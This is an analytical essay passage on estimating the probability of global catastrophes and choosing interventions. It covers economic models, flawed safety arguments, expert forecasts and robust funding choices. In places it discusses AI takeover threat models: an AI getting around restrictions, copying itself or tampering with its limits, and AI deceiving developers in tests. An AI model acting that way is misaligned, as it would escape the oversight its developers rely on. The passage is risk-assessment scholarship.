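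The choice can also depend on a value judgement. Martin and Pindyck made rough estimates for seven catastrophes, each worth averting on its own. With moderate aversion to risk, the best set to avert in their model has five, leaving out climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With stronger aversion, the set gains climate catastrophe but loses bioterrorism and storms. More research on the catastrophes wouldn't settle how averse to risk a government should be. Martin and Pindyck suggest trying a range of values to find which parameters are critical and should be the focus of research.

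This matters more to governments than to most private funders, since a programme costing 20 million dollars has no visible effect on world consumption, though many small projects together can. If averting each of many catastrophes costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%, the optimal policy in the model, with moderate risk aversion, is to stop after 17. The original model treats a catastrophe as a loss of consumption, and *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin, 2017) extends it to include deaths.

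### How much future there is to save

In Martin and Pindyck's model, the risk of other catastrophes makes it more valuable to avert a given one, because a further loss does more harm when people are poorer. The effect reverses for extinction, because preventing one extinction is worth less if another is likely to follow. David Thorstad, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, builds on this in *High risk, low reward*.

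In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value v, and the risk of extinction in each century is always P. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

v + (1 − P) × v + (1 − P)² × v + … = v / P

Suppose an intervention cuts the risk by a fraction r, in this century only. The value of the future is then

- without the intervention: (1 − P) × v / P
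- with the intervention: (1 − (1 − r) × P) × v / P

The difference is r × P × v / P, which equals r × v. The risk cancels out again, this time because a higher risk means the intervention removes more risk but leaves less future to save.

| Risk per century | Value if humanity survives this century | Risk removed by a 10% cut | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 centuries | 2 points | 0.1 centuries |
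| 2% | 50 centuries | 0.2 points | 0.1 centuries |
| 0.2% | 500 centuries | 0.02 points | 0.1 centuries |

Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of one century. This affects how programmes that reduce the same extinction risk compare with other uses of the money, such as reducing poverty, but not how they rank against each other, because v is the same for each. A higher estimate of the risk doesn't make a 10% cut in it worth more.

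If an intervention instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point is worth half the value of a century when the risk is 2%, and a twentieth when it is 20%. Thorstad also considers a future in which each century is worth more than the last. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, a 10% cut in risk is worth 5 times the value of the present century when the risk is 2%, and half the value of the present century when it is 20%.

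*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that a constant extinction risk might be far below 0.1% a year. In the simplest model, a lower constant risk would raise the value of an absolute reduction of one percentage point, but not the value of a relative reduction of 10%.

A stronger reply is that the risk may fall later. Many people who think extinction is likely also believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", which will end once it learns to manage dangerous technology. If the danger lasts for N centuries and the risk then drops to L per century, the intervention is worth

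r × v × [1 − (1 − P)ᴺ] + r × P × (1 − P)ᴺ⁻¹ × v × (1 − L) / L

The table shows the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by 10%, assuming the risk is 20% per century while the danger lasts.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

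When the danger is temporary, a higher present risk makes the same percentage cut more valuable, as most people expect. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 16 centuries when that risk is 20%, but about two when it is 2%. The length of the dangerous period and the later risk matter even more, and Carlsmith's six premises include neither.

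Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough or soon enough. Wealthier societies may spend more on safety, but he points out that new safety technology can be dangerous too. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but he thinks misaligned AI or an engineered disease could probably spread to nearby colonies. He leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of one body able to manage the risks. This is a large omission when comparing AI programmes, since making powerful AI safe might also reduce the risk in many later centuries.

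A funder can avoid much of this dispute by counting only benefits to people alive today. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* takes this approach, and Thorstad accepts that these benefits alone may justify some interventions.

### Whether anyone has acted on the models

It is unclear whether any of the eight models has changed a real grant or policy. The papers that introduced them are weak evidence either way, because a paper can rarely report what people did after reading it. Several of the modellers also weren't trying to guide an immediate decision.

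The Future Fund's contest came close to directly testing whether an estimate could change a funder's plans, because the fund had said in advance how low an estimate would do so. Bates's headline figure was low enough and the essay later won a prize, but the prize doesn't show that the fund moved other money because of the argument. The model of the Santa Barbara oil platforms had a much clearer effect, since it helped produce an agreement that became state law.

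The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) noted that practitioners had yet to adopt Martin and Pindyck's approach, and that accounting for every possible disaster might be too difficult.

In the GCRI essay on risk analysis, Baum explains why good analysis often goes unused. Decision-makers may have to act before it is ready, or may not want it. Government agencies often have to focus on local, near-term and likely problems. Much of GCRI's funding was restricted to research, which left less time for talking to the people who might use the results. Baum recommends involving them from the start, because they can help researchers see which analyses would be useful.

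## What can be checked when the catastrophe cannot be tested

Decision-makers who use a risk model have to judge how likely it is to be wrong. When the estimated probability of a catastrophe is very low, the chance that the model is wrong can matter more than anything in it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg explain why in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), using the debate over whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth.

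### When the argument itself may be wrong

A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be one in a thousand if it did. Then

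P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the report's argument. A safety measure that halved the report's figure would remove only about 0.05% of the total risk. Checking the argument would be far more useful, since people can still cancel the experiment.

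One in a thousand may be too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1–1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and journals don't retract every flawed paper. Errors can enter an argument in three ways:

- The background theory may be wrong. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but he left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered.
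- The model may leave something out. An American nuclear test in 1954 released 15 megatons instead of the expected four to eight, because the designers had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.
- The calculation may contain a mistake. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Giving the inputs wider ranges would not have caught any of these errors.

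Part of the safety report for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the report: the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be around to observe it. Their corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

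Physicists have quoted even smaller numbers for the Large Hadron Collider. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of them spoke at a conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there were a one-in-a-billion chance that his argument was wrong, and a one-in-a-billion risk if it was, the total risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, or 10²² times his figure.

The hardest number to estimate is the risk of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues calculated that for the Large Hadron Collider, this risk would have to be below 0.15% if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and the argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. They saw no good reason to assume it was that low. But a flaw in a safety argument isn't evidence of danger, and they offered no estimate of their own.

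For AI, the correction can go either way, because the estimates aren't close to zero. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Carlsmith's argument is badly flawed, for example because it leaves out important routes to catastrophe. His 5% estimate falls to about 3% if the risk given a flawed argument is 0.1%, but rises to 15% if that risk is 30%.

### Models that leave out what the argument depends on

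Physicists can at least base their collider models on well-tested theories. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) considers what a formal model would need before it could test the argument that a very powerful AI would kill everyone. The paper examines the claim that pursuing virtually any specified goal to the extreme would lead to human extinction, but takes no position on whether it is true.

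A rocket example illustrates the method. Alice has pointed her rocket at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A crude model in which the Moon moves might test Bob's argument, but a model in which the Moon stands still can't, however accurately it represents the engines.

They then apply the same test to each step of the AI argument.

| Step in the argument | What the model must contain | An example that fails |
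|---|---|---|
| People can't specify exactly what they value | Concepts such as harm that the modeller hasn't simply built in | A game with two actions, "help" and "harm" |
| A badly specified goal gives the AI reasons to disrupt its surroundings | Surroundings that the AI can take apart | A virtual conference venue made of fixed objects |
| Extreme disruption kills everyone | An outcome that represents human extinction | A racing game in which a boat can crash |
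| The AI can get around restrictions | People to act through, a way to copy itself, restrictions it can tamper with, or effects its designers didn't foresee | A model of the Earth built in Minecraft |

For a rigorous answer, the model must also be simple enough for experts to find a strategy for the AI and prove that it is close to the best one. The real world, which meets every condition in the table, is far too complicated for this analysis. Simple games are easy to solve but don't meet the table's conditions. Experiments are an alternative, but informative ones might require building the kind of AI that people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger, if it exists.

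The paper doesn't prove this. It shows that each condition makes a model more complicated, but leaves open whether researchers could split the problem into smaller parts and study those separately. Its claim also assumes an AI that can pursue its goal without limit, so even a proof wouldn't show that any AI people can build is dangerous.

Carlsmith avoids the difficulty by using probabilities in place of mechanisms. He assigns a 40% chance to alignment being difficult, but his model doesn't represent how an AI acquires faulty goals or evades restrictions. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but the arithmetic can't be used to test that premise.

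### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider the ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic, and conclude that none of them works for extinction by AI.

One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. But no past event closely resembles extinction by AI. Forecasters have looked at animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

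Another way to assess a catastrophe that cannot be tested is to use a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts, and physics connects an asteroid's size to the damage it does. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

A forecaster's track record is of little use for judging forecasts of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always gives the true probability. G does the same, except that G gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the two forecast different sets of ordinary events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would score better under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the other common rule.

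These totals are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so luck hides the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. If every question were about such an event, about 1,000 would be enough. G would expect ten of those 1,000 events to happen, but only about five would. Researchers could therefore test whether forecasters generally exaggerate small risks, but nobody would know whether the result applied to extinction by AI.

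Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. These are plausible reasons for bias, but the essay doesn't measure the bias and leaves out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk.

### Acting without reliable numbers

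The usual reply is that nobody can avoid making a judgement. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities for lack of anything better. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA could not wait for a large sample of launches to measure the risk of disaster. Its managers were aiming for a risk of one in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put it at about one in 100.

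A decision also reveals something about the probability behind it. Suppose a government rejects a measure that costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe. If costs and benefits are all that matter, it is acting as though the catastrophe's probability is below 1%:

$10 billion / (0.1 × $10 trillion) = 0.01

This requires only judging whether the risk is above or below 1%. If the measure cost $10 million, the threshold would be 0.001%, and even a very unreliable estimate might be enough. Estimates therefore need to be most reliable for expensive measures.

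Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government must be able to justify restrictions on AI to the people they burden, and that a guess isn't a justification. They put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict AI, while Price puts it on anyone who wants to dismiss the risk, since wrongly dismissing it could be disastrous. Price borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas: hospitals accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. His approach to AI risk is closer to the hospital's, and Narayanan and Kapoor's approach to restrictions is closer to the court's.

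Neither side's argument is complete. Price says that his rule won't lead people to chase absurdly small risks in this case, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. His defence relies on the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and one of their readers asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk.

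### Better methods cost more

Some ways of producing a number are better than others. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They rated each method for its use of evidence, its treatment of uncertainty, how easy it is for a small research group to use, and how useful its results are. Here are some of their ratings:

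| Method | Use of evidence | Treatment of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting detailed scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
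| Averaging experts' opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The ratings are informal. In one example from the review, two groups used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million because they interpreted the evidence differently. Every source on AI in the review relied at least partly on personal opinion.

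Baum noticed that the methods with the best results tend to be the hardest to use. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, he adds that many of the claims don't estimate what they seem to. The probability that a nuclear war causes civilisation to collapse, for example, has two parts:

P(war and collapse) = P(war) × P(collapse | war)

Most of the studies in the review don't estimate the second part, which depends on how well survivors cope. The omission matters when comparing interventions, because diplomacy acts on the first part and food stocks mainly on the second.

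Baum also questions how often anyone needs the probability. If an action reduces a risk and has no drawbacks, it is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accept that better methods are generally harder to use, but reply that researchers could easily improve on current practice in both respects. According to their original review, for example, a few hours of training with free tools can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but few people who publish estimates report having done any.

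### How the 2022 forecasts have scored

The best test so far of people who forecast these risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. FRI reports that both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability they gave to what happened.

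| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four mistakes are closer to a single large one, since the same improvements in language models probably explain most of the results. Forecasters made the opposite mistake about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50.

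Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. The no-change rule would also keep scoring well until a catastrophe happened, because it always predicts that none will.

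Accuracy wasn't correlated with long-term estimates, so the mistakes about AI don't show which group's estimates to use. Faster progress is still a reason for some superforecasters to worry more, because those who put the risk of extinction by AI at 0.225% by 2100 said after the tournament that they would raise it to 1% if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070.

For forecasts beyond 2030, the tournament rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. In a summary written with FRI, Rose Hadshar reports that the participants who were most accurate at this gave lower risk estimates. This may be a sign of good judgement, but the superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and many of them already knew each other's views.

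### Two panels with different catastrophes

Two large expert surveys published in 2026 seem to disagree widely about AI risk over the next few years. The median expert on FRI's panel gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's reasoning and then answer again. These experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody takes extra precautions.

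| | FRI's panel | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | More than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm such as the global collapse of democracy |
| Question | One forecast for all AI catastrophes | A separate forecast for each risk |
| Period | Until the end of 2030 | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
| Figure reported | Median | Mean |
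| Result | 0.3% | Over 10% for 18 risks, including 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities |

The thresholds are far apart. Ten per cent of humanity is more than 800 million people, while $100 billion is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

FRI's panel also answered a question with a much lower threshold, which allows a rough comparison. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15%, some fifty times the panel's forecast for the larger catastrophe. Much of the apparent disagreement between the surveys therefore comes from how they define a catastrophe.

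Some of the difference probably remains. If 18 independent risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 85%. The real figure should be lower because the risks overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The Delphi study also reports means, which a few very high answers can raise, and includes political and social harms that FRI's question leaves out. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have had different harms in mind and that the thresholds for different harms may not be equally serious. They describe the results as summaries of expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

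A definition can also contain a value judgement. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) objects that Bostrom's influential definition of an existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach the highest possible level of technology. That definition would count a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology as an existential catastrophe. Two people could agree about what will happen and still give different probabilities of an existential catastrophe, because they disagree about which futures are bad. The paper recommends studying extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having.

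### Partial checks

Researchers can test some of the inputs to a risk estimate even when they cannot test the total. Ord and colleagues suggest comparing a model's predictions with smaller, more common disasters. Forecasts by FRI's panel allow this. For example, its median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and to $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI will publish its figure long before anyone knows which scenario was right, but a figure far outside that range would still show that the experts had misjudged how quickly losses grow.

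A model that is right about small disasters may still be wrong about large ones. Checking a model against small events works for asteroids because the same physics applies to asteroids of all sizes. AI-assisted fraud and a takeover by AI may have little in common, so years of accurate fraud forecasts would be weak evidence about a takeover.

Near misses can help in estimating the probability of a catastrophe if they share most of its causes. Suppose there is a 0.4% chance each year that an asteroid of a certain size hits the Earth. There is a 67% chance that none will hit in a century, so a century's record of impacts alone could make the danger look like zero. Beard and colleagues point out that counting asteroids that narrowly missed would give a better estimate. People disagree about what counts as a near miss for AI, because it is unclear whether an AI that deceives its developers in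 a test is close to one that could take over.

Another check is to find separate arguments for the same conclusion. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for doing this:

1. Several physical theories imply that any black hole the collider made would quickly evaporate.
2. If it didn't evaporate, it probably couldn't lose its electric charge either. Cosmic rays would then already have made similar black holes that the Earth would have trapped.
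3. If it could do both, it would either grow too slowly to matter or grow so fast that similar black holes would already have destroyed certain stars that astronomers can still see.

Each argument covers a way the previous one could fail. Published estimates of AI risk offer much less of this protection, because ten of the eleven models that Bates found reused Carlsmith's steps. Agreement among those models wouldn't show that the steps were right.

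Ord and colleagues also recommend that one team estimate the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that the two teams take turns criticising each other's work. This could catch mistakes in a model before anyone relies on it, but not a mistaken belief that both teams share.

The most useful checks for choosing between interventions may be on the interventions themselves, since their ranking often doesn't depend on the total risk. Researchers can measure whether a safeguard stops novices from getting dangerous help from an AI, even though they can't measure how likely the novices are to start a pandemic. The results may not apply to more capable AI, so researchers would have to repeat the tests.

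### Choosing what works in several models

When these checks can't show which model is right, a funder can look for an intervention that does reasonably well in all the plausible models. The table shows invented figures for three programmes that cost the same. Each number is the risk removed, in percentage points, if a given model is correct. A programme's "largest regret" is the most its risk reduction falls short of the best programme's in any of the three models.

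| Programme | Misaligned AI is the main danger | Misuse is the main danger | Concentrated power is the main danger | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Restricting downloadable models | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.67 | 2.5 |
| Reporting AI accidents | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 2 |

Alignment research has the best average result if the three models are equally likely. Accident reporting has the smallest regret and is the only programme that helps in every model. Restricting downloadable AI models is best against misuse, but increases risk if the main danger is a few companies controlling AI.

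The funder can choose between alignment research and accident reporting without exact probabilities. If the other two models are equally likely, alignment research has the higher average whenever the misaligned AI model has more than about a 27% chance of being right. People who put that chance at 40% and 80% could agree to fund alignment research, while someone who put it at 10% would prefer accident reporting.

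The result depends on which models the funder includes. Without the concentrated power model, restricting downloadable models would have the highest average, and its largest regret would be no larger than accident reporting's. A programme that does well in three models can still fail if all three leave out the same danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a version of this approach, in which governments adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. The second condition rules out anything like insurance, which is a waste of money if nothing goes wrong. One of their readers suggested also requiring policies to help if the risk is high. Some costly measures would meet that requirement but not the original one, so a government still has to decide how much weight to give the high estimates.

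Some evidence suggests that people can agree on priorities without agreeing on the risk. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2%. According to Hadshar, when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the different dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely. When FRI asked the superforecasters after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on these dangers, they gave the largest share to nuclear war. They may have favoured AI in the earlier question because they thought it was underfunded compared with other dangers, a judgement that depends on current spending as much as on risk.
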